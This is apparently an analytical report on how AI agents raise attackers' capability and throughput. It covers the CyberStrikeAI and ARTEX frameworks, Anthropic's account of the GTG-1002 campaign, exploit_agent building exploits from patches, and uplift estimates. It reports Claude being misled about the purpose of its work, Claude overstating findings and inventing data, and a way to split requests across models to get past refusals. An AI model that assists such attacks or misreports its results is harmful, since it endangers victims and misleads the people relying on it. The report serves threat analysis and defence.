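Reports of misuse increased in the autumn. *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes one campaign, based on an analysis by the security company TrendAI. In November, Kaspersky reported attacks on educational organisations in Africa and Latin America in which CyberStrikeAI helped intruders go from exploring a network to controlling it completely. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) reports that hackers linked to China used CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX, a similar free tool.

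*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, states that these tools do not change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target, but allow faster attacks on more organisations, which is throughput uplift. Italy's agency adds that the tools let less experienced attackers achieve results that used to depend on skill and resources, which is capability uplift. The two descriptions are compatible because the tools can let inexperienced attackers use existing techniques that they could not use before.

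### What happens when a free tool disappears

ThreatBook, a Chinese cybersecurity company, announced on 30 September 2026 that it had acquired CyberStrikeAI. On 26 November, ThreatBook withdrew the open-source version with immediate effect because attackers were increasingly using such tools. It kept a closed version with more features for businesses whose identity it had verified, so the withdrawal also suited its commercial interests.

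The project had more than 1,300 forks on GitHub before its withdrawal, and The Hacker News found on 30 November that independent forks were still accessible. ThreatBook warned users that forks might be unsafe. An attacker can therefore still get the tool, but has to judge whether a copy is genuine, much like someone searching GitHub for a working exploit.

Removing public code may achieve little, as the case of ARTEX shows. Its developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October, but an English translation appeared there the same day. Researchers counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the Internet between June and 24 November, and 7,596 of them, about 90%, first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026).

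The count shows that removing the original did not return attackers to the position they were in before ARTEX existed. It differs from the number of attackers because many of the panels belong to researchers and professional testers, and a panel that moves to a new address is counted twice. The growth can't be attributed to the removal, since news of the attacks may have attracted users.

Free tools like this therefore change the baseline. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an attacker can compromise 10 organisations a month without AI, 40 with a free tool and a model anyone can download, and 50 with the same tool and a new commercial model. The new model adds 10 organisations to what the attacker could already do, while AI as a whole adds 40. The increase of 10 is relevant to a company deciding whether to release the model, and the increase of 40 to a government estimating how much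 AI has increased the danger.

If every developer compares a new model only with the tools already available, each release can appear to add little uplift even as the total keeps growing. A fixed baseline, like the 2021 one OpenAI suggests, avoids this problem.

Criminals also differ in how well they can use free software. CyberStrikeAI still needs a language model, and someone has to set it up. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals on Russian-language forums were asking for tutors, offering to work for free to learn, and looking for models without safeguards. He expects the larger change if sellers begin to run the tools for paying customers, who then wouldn't have to set up the software or the model.

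## The 2025 espionage campaign run with Claude Code

Unlike the low-skilled attacker in the FortiGate case, the group that ran an espionage campaign with Claude Code in September 2025 probably did not need AI for work beyond its own skills. Anthropic, which calls the group GTG-1002, believes it was a well-funded team sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude to operate freely available hacking tools against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them.

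### Who did what

The main source is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company detected the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts involved and notified affected organisations. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says it confirmed the successful intrusions but gives no exact number.

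GTG-1002 built software that divided each attack into tasks, gave them to several copies of Claude Code and tracked the results. Its operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the important steps.

| Phase | Claude | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the framework |
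| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' systems in parallel | Almost nothing |
| Exploitation | Looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploit code | Approved the move to a real attack |
| Spreading through the network | Collected credentials and tested where they worked | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to steal |
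| Documentation | Kept records throughout | Used them to resume work or hand it over |

Anthropic gives approximate times for two of these phases. Finding and exploiting a flaw took Claude one to four hours and the operator two to ten minutes. Extracting data from a database took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to 20 minutes. If Claude's shortest times match the operator's shortest and its longest match the operator's longest, Claude worked 18 to 30 times as long as the operator. One person could then, in principle, have overseen about 20 intrusions at once. In a shorter account, Anthropic estimates that there were perhaps four to six critical human decisions per hacking campaign.

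### Free tools and a custom framework

Nearly all the hacking tools were open-source programs that penetration testers use, such as network scanners, password crackers and software for attacking databases. The group's own development work was to connect these tools to Claude through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI models use other software. Claude could then run several tools together and act on the results.

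Anthropic infers that hacking capability depends increasingly on orchestrating widely available tools and less on technical innovation. It therefore expects the approach to spread.

Cybercriminals relied heavily on ready-made tools before AI arrived. This campaign was new in that a model chose among the tools and decided what to do next.

The case is also better evidence about public tools than about public exploit code. Anthropic does not report that Claude downloaded any exploits. In Anthropic's main example, Claude found a well-known type of flaw in a victim's system, researched ways to exploit it and wrote custom code. Published explanations may well have helped, but Anthropic does not say what Claude read.

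*Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning* (2025) describes a small experiment that links orchestration to public exploits more directly. It compares Claude Code with CheckMate, an agent guided by planning software, on a test system running an old version of the messaging software ActiveMQ. CheckMate identified the software, linked it to likely CVEs and the corresponding Metasploit modules, and broke in after three steps. Claude Code took 26 steps, following false leads and failing to match the software version to the most suitable CVE.

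CheckMate's advantage here came largely from choosing the right public exploit quickly. But this is a single example that CheckMate's developers picked to illustrate their system. Claude Code also abandoned some scans because it lacked the necessary permissions, which a better setup would have fixed.

Orchestration still took skill in 2025. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the operation. Once the framework existed, an operator could enter a target and click a button. A group able to build it could probably have used the underlying tools without Claude, but more slowly.

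### Objections about uplift

The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. If so, a well-monitored organisation was in little more danger than before. However, detection reduces an attacker's successes with or without AI, so it does not eliminate uplift. Suppose a team can attack 10 organisations without AI and 30 with it, and gets into 20% of them either way. AI raises the number of victims from two to six. If better detection halves the success rate, AI still triples the number of victims, from one to three.

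Some later attackers also automated their response to detection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russia-linked espionage group whose AI agents modified its malware whenever security products recognised it. Beaumont's argument applies less strongly to that group than to GTG-1002, which mostly used standard tools.

Critics also pointed out that few of the intrusions succeeded. If "a handful" means five, the success rate was 17%. How impressive that is depends on what the same group would have achieved by hand. If a human team had concentrated on 10 organisations and broken into half of them, it would also have had five victims, and AI would have saved labour without adding victims. If the human team had managed only two, AI would have more than doubled the total. Anthropic gives no such comparison.

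The objection that skilled operators might have done as well without AI is harder to answer. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, wrote that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. The 80–90% figure does not settle this, because it measures Claude's share of the work, not what the operators could have done without it. Password-cracking programs, which hackers used long before Claude existed, also do almost all the work of cracking a password.

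Klein said the work would have taken a team of about 10 people. CyberScoop quotes this as a judgement and gives no calculation. The estimate is roughly consistent with the 80–90% figure, since a person who does only a tenth to a fifth of the work can cover five to ten times as much. However, both numbers come from the same company, and neither is based on timing a human team.

*Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy* reports that other researchers went further, arguing that agents could not carry out multi-step attacks without human input and that they automated hacking little better than decades-old tools. The claim about human input is out of date. Within months, RAND's agent completed whole attack chains almost unaided, although on targets with no defenders watching. The comparison with older tools was more plausible in 2025, and Anthropic did not publish the evidence that could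 have refuted it.

Anthropic itself reported that Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented data, which is a further reason for doubt. Claude claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check its claims.

Having to check Claude's claims reduces the labour AI saves. Software can test a password automatically, but deciding whether a document is really secret may take a person who knows the subject. Anthropic called Claude's false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

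### Objections about credibility

Much of the criticism was about whether to believe Anthropic. The company published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as Internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can use to check whether the same attacker has been in their networks. It also did not answer technical questions from the press, according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). The technology news site The Stack noted that Anthropic's report did not name any of the open-source tools. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published indicators for another group that it believed was using language models.

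Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology companies and research labs. This helps those organisations protect themselves, but the public still cannot check the account. The lack of public indicators is not evidence for or against uplift, since an attack can leave the same traces whether a person or an agent runs the tools.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in how powerful its models appear. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused it of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta released such models, so he was not a neutral critic. An error in Anthropic's first announcement gave sceptics another reason for doubt. The company wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands in total, often several per second.

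Because Claude made false claims, investigators might have counted successes that never happened if they relied on its records of the attacks. Anthropic says it validated the intrusions but does not explain how.

Who the attackers were affects both the credibility of Anthropic's account and the estimate of uplift. Klein cited overlaps in infrastructure and behaviour with earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups. The operators also mostly kept office hours and took weekends off. China's Foreign Ministry said the country does not support hacking. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose maker was likely to notice them, and suggested they wanted the publicity. If Anthropic is wrong and the operators were less skilled or less well funded than a state-sponsored group, they could have done less without AI, so AI contributed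 more than the company's account implies.

The general pattern has become easier to believe since then. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes several similar operations and includes indicators of compromise. Security experts have largely applauded the report, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026). This does not confirm the details of the 2025 campaign, including the 80–90% estimate.

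### A year of banned accounts

GTG-1002 was an unusual user. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

Of the 832 users, 574 (69%) sought help preparing for attacks by developing capabilities, mostly malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used Claude as GTG-1002 did, for lateral movement, which means spreading from one system to others inside a victim's network.

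Verizon's 2026 data breach report, which used Anthropic's data, found that less than 2.5% of AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques, according to TechTarget. The National Law Review quotes the report as saying that the more novel cases chained several stages of an attack together or let an agent make decisions about targets. This supports Anthropic's view that orchestration is the new element, but it does not rule out capability uplift, because a technique that is common among hackers can still be beyond the person asking for help.

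Each account received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

- **Threat (up to 35 points):** how clear the user's malicious intent is, how skilled they seem and how they try to avoid detection.
- **Vulnerability (up to 35 points):** how far the model could enable the harm, and how easily the user's interface lends itself to automation.
- **Impact (up to 30 points):** the actual or potential consequences.

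Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any one makes the score zero. Guru and colleagues add them to keep partial warning signs visible. An account with 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact scores 60, even though it has no known victim. They say the scores measure how concerning a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

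GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100. It used 30 techniques, but several low-risk accounts used more, so the number of techniques cannot explain its score. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to how its framework chained techniques and let Claude act on the results.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but accept that better detection may have contributed. The ratio of medium- and higher-risk accounts to low-risk accounts rose from about 0.5 to about 1.3. That whole rise could have occurred without any change in attackers' behaviour if Anthropic had become roughly 2.5 times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to low-risk ones.

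Anthropic's scoring method could also raise the score, because it gives agents such as Claude Code more points than a chat window for being able to automate actions. An attacker who switches to an agent can therefore score higher without achieving more. This effect may be small, since the researchers found no statistically significant difference in overall risk between people who used different interfaces.

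The accounts cannot be used to measure counterfactual uplift, because everyone in the study used Claude and there is no comparison group. If a professional and a beginner each asked for the same password-stealing program, their accounts might show the same technique. But AI would have saved time for the professional, who could have written the program in a day, while the beginner could not have written it at all without AI.

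Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic takes the small gap as evidence that AI now does the technical work for people who lack the skill. That is plausible, but nobody recorded how many techniques the same people could use without AI.

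Sample selection causes further problems. Of the accounts Anthropic banned, the researchers included only those with enough recorded detail to analyse. The sample also leaves out attackers Anthropic never caught, those who used only other companies' models and those who used no AI. Adding a group of attackers who used no AI would not fix this unless the two groups were otherwise alike.

### What AI was worth to a skilled group

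The evidence on GTG-1002 supports throughput uplift but does not establish capability uplift. The group could build a complex attack system, and Anthropic found signs that the group handed its access to other teams for longer operations. A group like that could probably have carried out each step without AI. AI let it attack more organisations at once with fewer people.

The labour it saved was probably less than 80–90%, because that figure covers tactical work and apparently excludes the effort of building the framework. Suppose that an intrusion attempt takes 200 hours of human work without AI and 30 hours with it, and that the framework takes 2,000 hours to build. These are invented figures, but they show how the one-off cost changes the result for 30 targets:

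without AI: 30 × 200 = 6,000 hours

with AI: 2,000 + 30 × 30 = 2,900 hours

AI does 85% of the work on each target, but the group saves only about half the labour on its first campaign because it also has to build the framework. With fewer than 12 targets, working by hand would have been quicker. A second campaign of the same size can reuse the framework, so it takes only 900 hours and the group saves the full 85%.

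As CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX show, attackers no longer have to build their own framework. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, and that free frameworks such as PentAGI reproduce much of the same software. In the example above, if setting up a framework takes 100 hours instead of 2,000, AI saves labour from the first target.

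That change helps small groups most, because they were least able to spare the 2,000 hours. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking hacktivist used AI agents at every stage and gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics. This is a higher success rate than GTG-1002's, although political parties and media outlets may be easier to break into than large technology companies and governments.

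A state has less to gain from a free framework, since it can pay people to build one. The value of AI to a state depends largely on how scarce skilled hackers are. If the state could easily have assigned Klein's 10 people to the campaign, AI mainly saved their time. If it couldn't spare them, AI let it run a campaign it would otherwise have had to shrink or postpone.

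## Exploits built when there is no public code to copy

The argument that AI adds little because exploits are already public applies only to vulnerabilities with public exploits, which are about a quarter of the total even on a broad count. For the rest, an attacker has to write an exploit or find another way in. In November 2026, Google reported that attackers had automated this work with a system called exploit_agent, which studied patches, wrote exploits for the flaws the patches fixed, and launched them without waiting for a person. Google did not say how many victims there were, but tests of other AI systems leave little doubt that models can now write exploits nobody has published.

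### How exploit_agent worked

Google's analysts found exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed, and described it on 16 November in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Otto (2026) explains in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the system linked several agents to a mix of leading models and locally hosted ones. It continuously compared the code of widely used web software before and after each patch. When a fix appeared, it inferred the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it.

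A patch helps an attacker because it shows where the faulty code is. If a new version checks whether a user has permission to do something, the old version probably didn't. Skilled people could already work backwards from a patch this way, but reading each patch takes time. *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google published an excerpt in which exploit_agent examines the access controls of a WordPress plugin.

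Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that Google thinks attackers may find it more efficient to use models on patched flaws than on zero-days, because the material to read is limited. A security patch reveals that a flaw exists and roughly where it is, whereas someone hunting for a zero-day may search a whole program and find nothing. The disadvantage for attackers is that systems with the patch installed are no longer targets.

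Exploit_agent would have increased the output of even a team that could already write exploits from patches, since no small team can read every update to hundreds of web applications on the day it comes out. Whether it also gave its operator a new capability depends on how skilled the operator already was, and the evidence on that is mixed. The operator ran a fairly elaborate system of agents but left the server open to investigators, as the FortiGate attacker had done.

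### What Google saw in real attacks

The server contained data stolen from victims, so the operator had broken into some systems. The data suggested that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. But the server also held scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. According to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026), one script removed webshells planted by other attackers.

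Any of these tools could have produced the stolen data. Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator successfully attacked with exploit_agent (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). Google says attackers used such systems to exploit vulnerabilities automatically, but the published details do not link any particular theft to an exploit that exploit_agent wrote. A comment in the configuration file called the system a "pilot", so the operator may still have been testing it.

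Google saw other AI tools used against real organisations, although they automated less. An attacker used CAIRN, a free multi-agent framework, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another used a customised version of PentAGI to scan organisations across Asia between late August and early October. Scanning means looking for weaknesses, not breaking in. Markovic writes that these tools can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities and change tactics based on how the target responds.

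Most of the techniques were conventional. The attackers used stolen passwords and exploited unpatched systems, and John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said they were "still going after known, unfixed issues" with greater speed and scale. A flaw can be known before anyone has published an exploit for it, and writing that exploit used to require a specialist, so his remark doesn't show that AI adds little.

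### How much of the attack was automatic

Otto writes that no human took part at any stage of the intrusion, but Google, as he quotes it, said only that attackers had managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". A person still had to set up the server and supply the access keys for the models. The published accounts do not show that exploit_agent chose what to steal or what to do with it.

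Two other details support the narrower reading. Mancini's *Google* (2026), a story for The Hill, reports that Google rated the threat "Stage 5", in which models carry out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. InternetUA's *Google попередила про появу повністю автономних кібератак із використанням ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account based on BleepingComputer's reporting, says Google expected simple attacks needing little or no human help within three months, and complex ones within six. Google probably would not have made that forecast if it thought exploit_agent had already run whole attacks alone.

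The narrower claim still matters for counterfactual uplift, because public code lets attackers skip writing the exploit themselves. It was also new to Google, which had said in September that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. Attackers may have made that advance in the following two months, or Google may only then have found a server that revealed it.

Google says automatic exploitation frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", leaving traffic and traces of code that make them easier to detect. They also produce exploits that don't work. After the developers of the programming language PHP patched two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, most of them non-functional and probably AI-generated. A system that tests its own exploits can discard those that fail, but each failure on a real target may warn a defender.

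### PaperCut and the value of a few days

A better-documented example of models writing exploits quickly involves the print management software PaperCut. Attackers were already using two of its flaws together as zero-days in late August 2026. After disclosure, security researchers and the company Huntress used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Riley reports that a campaign tracked by the security company GreyNoise four days after disclosure hit hundreds of organisations, and that its operators are believed to have built their exploits with language models. They took control of one victim's whole network of accounts within minutes.

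This campaign is closer to evidence of real harm from AI-written exploits than anything on the exploit_agent server, but it does not show that the attackers needed AI. Householder and colleagues found that half of the vulnerabilities that get a public exploit get one within two days, so finished code might have been available by the fourth day anyway. The researchers' one-day result also measures what experts can do with a model. They could test their exploits on their own copies of the software and would have recognised a false success.

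If AI only let the attackers start sooner, the gain depends on how fast defenders install patches. Compare an attacker who has an exploit one day after disclosure with one who has it after eight. The median company in the study cited by Jacobs and colleagues fixed 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities in a month. If that is also the chance that a given system gets a given patch within a month, the share patched during the extra week is:

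1 − 0.845^(7/30) = 3.9%

The faster attacker then finds only about 4% more vulnerable systems than the slower one. But if half of the remaining systems install the patch every week, as might happen with a well-publicised flaw, the faster attacker finds twice as many. Speed therefore helps most against organisations that patch quickly, while against slow ones, whether an attacker ever gets a working exploit matters much more than how soon.

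Faisal reports that Google's researchers put the realistic time for patching systems exposed to the Internet at about 24 hours. That advice makes sense for software that systems like exploit_agent monitor. An organisation that takes months to patch would not be much safer if attackers went back to writing exploits by hand, as long as they still wrote them eventually.

### Exploits for flaws nobody has patched

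For a zero-day, there is no patch to compare and no official description to read. In May 2026, Google said it had found a criminal attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering systems through a browser, and the attacker planned to use it widely.

The attackers may never have used the exploit successfully. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that the company's discovery of the exploit may have prevented its use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the criminals' errors probably interfered as well. The case is strong evidence that these attackers were not limited to publicly available exploits, since there was presumably none for them to copy. It is much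 weaker evidence of uplift in completed attacks, because the attackers still had to use the exploit competently.

Attackers are exploiting more zero-days. Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier that year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. However, August is only one month, and the count includes flaws that people found and exploited without AI.

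### How the ability has grown

Tests show more directly what models can do without a finished exploit. In October 2025, a study of 100 web vulnerabilities found that models produced valid exploit code for 8% of them from the descriptions alone (95% confidence interval about 4% to 15%). At that time, whether exploit code was public was a fairly good guide to what an attacker could get from a model, because models usually failed without code to copy.

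CVE-GENIE, also from 2025, built exploits for nine of 15 vulnerabilities from descriptions alone. Its score is far higher, but the cases were easy and its agents could test their attempts. Both the choice of vulnerabilities and the available tools can change such a score severalfold, so a rise from one study to the next does not by itself measure progress.

On ExploitGym, the benchmark used to test DoGNAVY-Exploit, Claude Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. That would be about 18% and 14% of the 869 tasks counted in DoGNAVY-Exploit's test. Agents in ExploitGym start from a known vulnerability, so an attacker with only a vague description would have more work to do.

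DoGNAVY-Exploit's parallel agents also reached 157 with downloadable models. An attacker denied access to a leading model may therefore be able to make up some of the difference with a better framework and more computing, though the tie does not show that the downloadable models were individually as good as Mythos Preview.

In November 2026, the company Anyday tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. The model got at least as far as a crash on more than 200 patched flaws. A crash shows that the model reached the flaw and made the program fail, which can interrupt a service but does not give the attacker control of it. Jang and colleagues' agents often got no further than a crash on kernel flaws, so GLM-5.3 may have produced far fewer than 200 working exploits.

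Anyday found no public counterpart for 80% of the working exploits. If its search was thorough, that is clear evidence that the model did more than copy. Public exploits are scattered across many sites, and any that Anyday missed would make the figure too high. The company also sells a related service, so it benefits if customers believe that patched flaws are easy to exploit.

The 80% does not show whether public code made the model's task easier. That depends on q, the share of the tested flaws that had public exploits:

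success rate with a public exploit / success rate without one = (0.20 / q) / (0.80 / (1 − q))

If q was 20%, the ratio is 1, and the model did equally well with and without public code. If q was 5%, the ratio is 4.75, and the model did nearly five times as well on flaws with public exploits. That could be because it remembered or found some of those exploits, or because those flaws were easier.

The median cost in Anyday's test was $25.42, which would pay for about half an hour of an expert's time at the $50 an hour that Fang and colleagues assumed. That is little time for writing a new exploit, since Zhu and colleagues allowed an expert an hour and a half just to explore a website. But the median doesn't show how expensive the costliest cases were, and if it covers only successes, it also leaves out what an attacker spends on failed attempts.

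GLM-5.3 is open-weight, so its maker cannot withdraw it from people who already have a copy, or see what they do with it. Its abilities are therefore part of the baseline, like the free frameworks, even for flaws with no exploit on GitHub.

The leading closed models can do considerably more. On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. The network was hardened, and AISI had not planted a way in. Both models did original security research during the attack rather than only running existing exploits. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

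Three conditions made the attack easier than a real one:

- AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so an ordinary user might have met refusals.
- Nobody was defending the network, so the models could make as much noise as they liked.
- A setup error gave the models extra access at the start, which may have spared them part of the work of getting in.

These conditions make the result a poor estimate of how often the models would succeed against a real company. If GPT-5.6 Sol was tested in the same way, the conditions are a much weaker explanation for why it failed and the newer models succeeded. The result also concerns a whole network, so it cannot be compared directly with the 8% for web vulnerabilities or the 157 exploits on ExploitGym.

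### Public code excuses less

As models get better at writing exploits, the public code accounts for less of what an attacker can do with the models. In an invented example, an attacker is interested in 100 vulnerabilities, 20 of which have public exploits, and can make 80% of those exploits work. Without AI, the attacker can exploit 16 vulnerabilities. An AI system gives the attacker a second chance at those 20 and a first chance at the other 80, and it has the same probability b of building an exploit for each.

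| | Weak builder (b = 10%) | Strong builder (b = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Public code only, no AI | 16 | 16 |
| AI without finished exploits | 10 | 50 |
| AI and public code | 24.4 | 58 |
| Added by AI | 8.4 | 42 |
| Added by finished exploits | 14.4 | 8 |

An attacker without AI can use public code to exploit two-thirds of the vulnerabilities that are exploitable with the weak builder, so a developer could reasonably say that most of the danger already existed. With the strong builder, public code alone covers just over a quarter of the exploitable vulnerabilities, and that argument does not apply to the other 42.

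If a model's answer is already on Exploit-DB, that is good evidence of low marginal risk for that vulnerability, but it is not evidence about other vulnerabilities, which may have no entry in the archive. Developers who test their models only on vulnerabilities with public exploits would therefore miss most of the strong builder's uplift. Rohlf's count suggests that the 15 vulnerabilities in the 2024 GPT-4 experiment came close to being such a test.

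The table also shows that finished exploits help a model less when it is better at building its own, as with retrieval in the three-arm example, because it can write many of the exploits it would otherwise have fetched. How much they still help depends on the vulnerability. A leading model may gain almost nothing from a published exploit for a simple web application flaw, but Opus 4.6 more than doubled its score on a difficult kernel flaw when it had reference code. Even when a model could write the exploit itself, fetching one may save time and money.

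### What retrieval means for a model that builds exploits

Exploit_agent had to fetch each new version of the software to see what had changed, but it did not need finished exploits. Faisal notes that patched flaws come with code changes, release notes and public research, which a model can read. A question such as "does the model need web search?" therefore covers several kinds of material, and the amount of work left for the attacker varies greatly depending on which kind the model finds.

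| Material | What it provides | Why people publish it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE description | The affected software and type of flaw | Defenders need to know what to fix |
| Security advisory | Affected versions and sometimes an explanation of the attack | Defenders need to judge the urgency |
| Patch | The location of the faulty code | Users have to install it |
| Proof-of-concept code | A way to trigger the flaw | Researchers want to demonstrate or detect it |
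| Finished exploit | A reusable attack | Penetration testers use it |

Publishers have some control over when the material in the last two rows is public. A researcher can delay a proof of concept until most people have patched, and GitHub can remove an exploit during a major attack. But nobody can give a patch to every user while withholding it from attackers, and in open-source software anyone can read the exact lines that changed. A model that can build exploits from patches therefore weakens the argument that restricting exploit code gives defenders more time.

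Delaying publication of exploit code would still help against attackers whose models cannot build the exploit, but it would also still deprive defenders of code they use for testing. If the most capable attackers no longer need the published code, delay protects defenders less than it used to.

To measure what public exploit code adds, researchers should give two groups of agents the description, advisory and patch, and give only one group the exploit. Jang and colleagues' kernel test came close to this design. Cutting off the web completely removes patches and advisories as well as exploits, and an agent's score drops for all of those reasons. In arm B of the three-arm trial, a person whose AI system cannot search should therefore still be able to give it the patch.

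Removing the patch too would instead test what the model can do from a description before a fix is available. The materials can also partly replace one another, as the patch replaced the advisory in Ullah and colleagues' sqlparse case.

An AI developer can block requests to find or write an exploit, but requests to compare two versions of a program and explain what changed are harder to block because programmers do this routinely. Maintainers do it to review a fix, and defenders do it to decide whether they are exposed. An attacker could ask for the same explanation, then use a less restricted model to build the exploit.

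## Whether easier exploitation leads to more attacks

An AI system that makes more exploits work does not necessarily cause more break-ins, because the number also depends on whether attackers choose to attack, which organisations they try and how often. A break-in may also do little harm if the attacker never uses the access. In 2025, Google DeepMind and SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, each proposed a way to estimate a model's effect on real attacks from its test scores.

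### Finding the expensive steps

In the DeepMind framework, Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of an attack stage that used to be too slow or difficult for most attackers. To look for such stages, they picked seven typical attack chains, drawing on Google's records of cyber incidents and of more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in attacks. They compare this set to the basket of goods economists use to measure inflation. Researchers can recalculate the cost of the same attacks as models improve.

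For each stage, they consider how much time, labour and knowledge a human attacker needs, and how hard it is to repeat the stage on many targets. A stage that often stops attackers is a bottleneck, and making any other stage easier helps much less. Suppose an intrusion takes 40 hours, of which the exploit takes only two because the code is public. An AI system that makes the exploit instant saves 5% of the time, while one that only halves the time spent on everything else saves 47.5%.

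Rodriguez and colleagues also tested an early version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 new challenges from different stages of an attack. It solved 12, including eight of the ten simplest and none of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI let attackers work faster and at larger scale but did not yet give them new capabilities. AISI's December 2026 test shows that this result is out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that other evaluations concentrated on exploitation and neglected stages such as avoiding detection and keeping access. That criticism is still relevant to public exploits, because a downloaded exploit helps least at those stages.

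The seven chains may not represent ordinary crime well, because the researchers judged how likely each one was based on the activity of advanced hacking groups, many of them linked to states. The framework also doesn't predict how many attacks will follow when exploitation becomes easier, which depends on how attackers respond.

### From costs to expected damage

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI's paper of December 2025, tries to estimate that response. It models nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage, and calculates for each:

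expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers estimated these four factors for a world in which AI is no real help, and again for attackers with unrestricted access to AI models of different abilities. They measured a model's ability by the hardest tasks it can complete on two hacking benchmarks.

In the scenario closest to the use of public exploit code, a criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in Internet-facing software, then demands a ransom for both the stolen data and the encrypted files. The match is only approximate because the group could use its own zero-day exploit instead of public code for a one-day.

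This is the only scenario for which the researchers asked human experts how much AI would help. Nine of the 43 people they approached took part. The model has ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had up to 50 estimates to make, which they revised after a group discussion. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 make the same estimates while playing five different experts.

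The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities (the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage) were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the factors are multiplied. If the model's estimate is 55% lower for each of the three quantities, the product is 0.45³, or about 9% of the human figure. The increase in the scenario's total damage that the human experts expected from AI was sometimes more than ten times the model's estimate.

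The answer for this scenario can therefore change tenfold depending on who makes the estimates, and no data shows who is right. Nobody has measured how a benchmark score translates into a number of attackers. One expert's estimate of the number of attackers with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because the expert ignored the baseline. The baseline is also uncertain, because attackers rarely reveal how often they try and fail. The paper advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

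The direction of the results is more informative. Late-2025 AI increased the number of groups attacking small companies and the number of successful attacks. For large companies, the number of attackers hardly changed, and expected damage fell. The researchers think the fall partly results from how the language model estimated uncertainty, so it is weak evidence that AI makes large companies safer.

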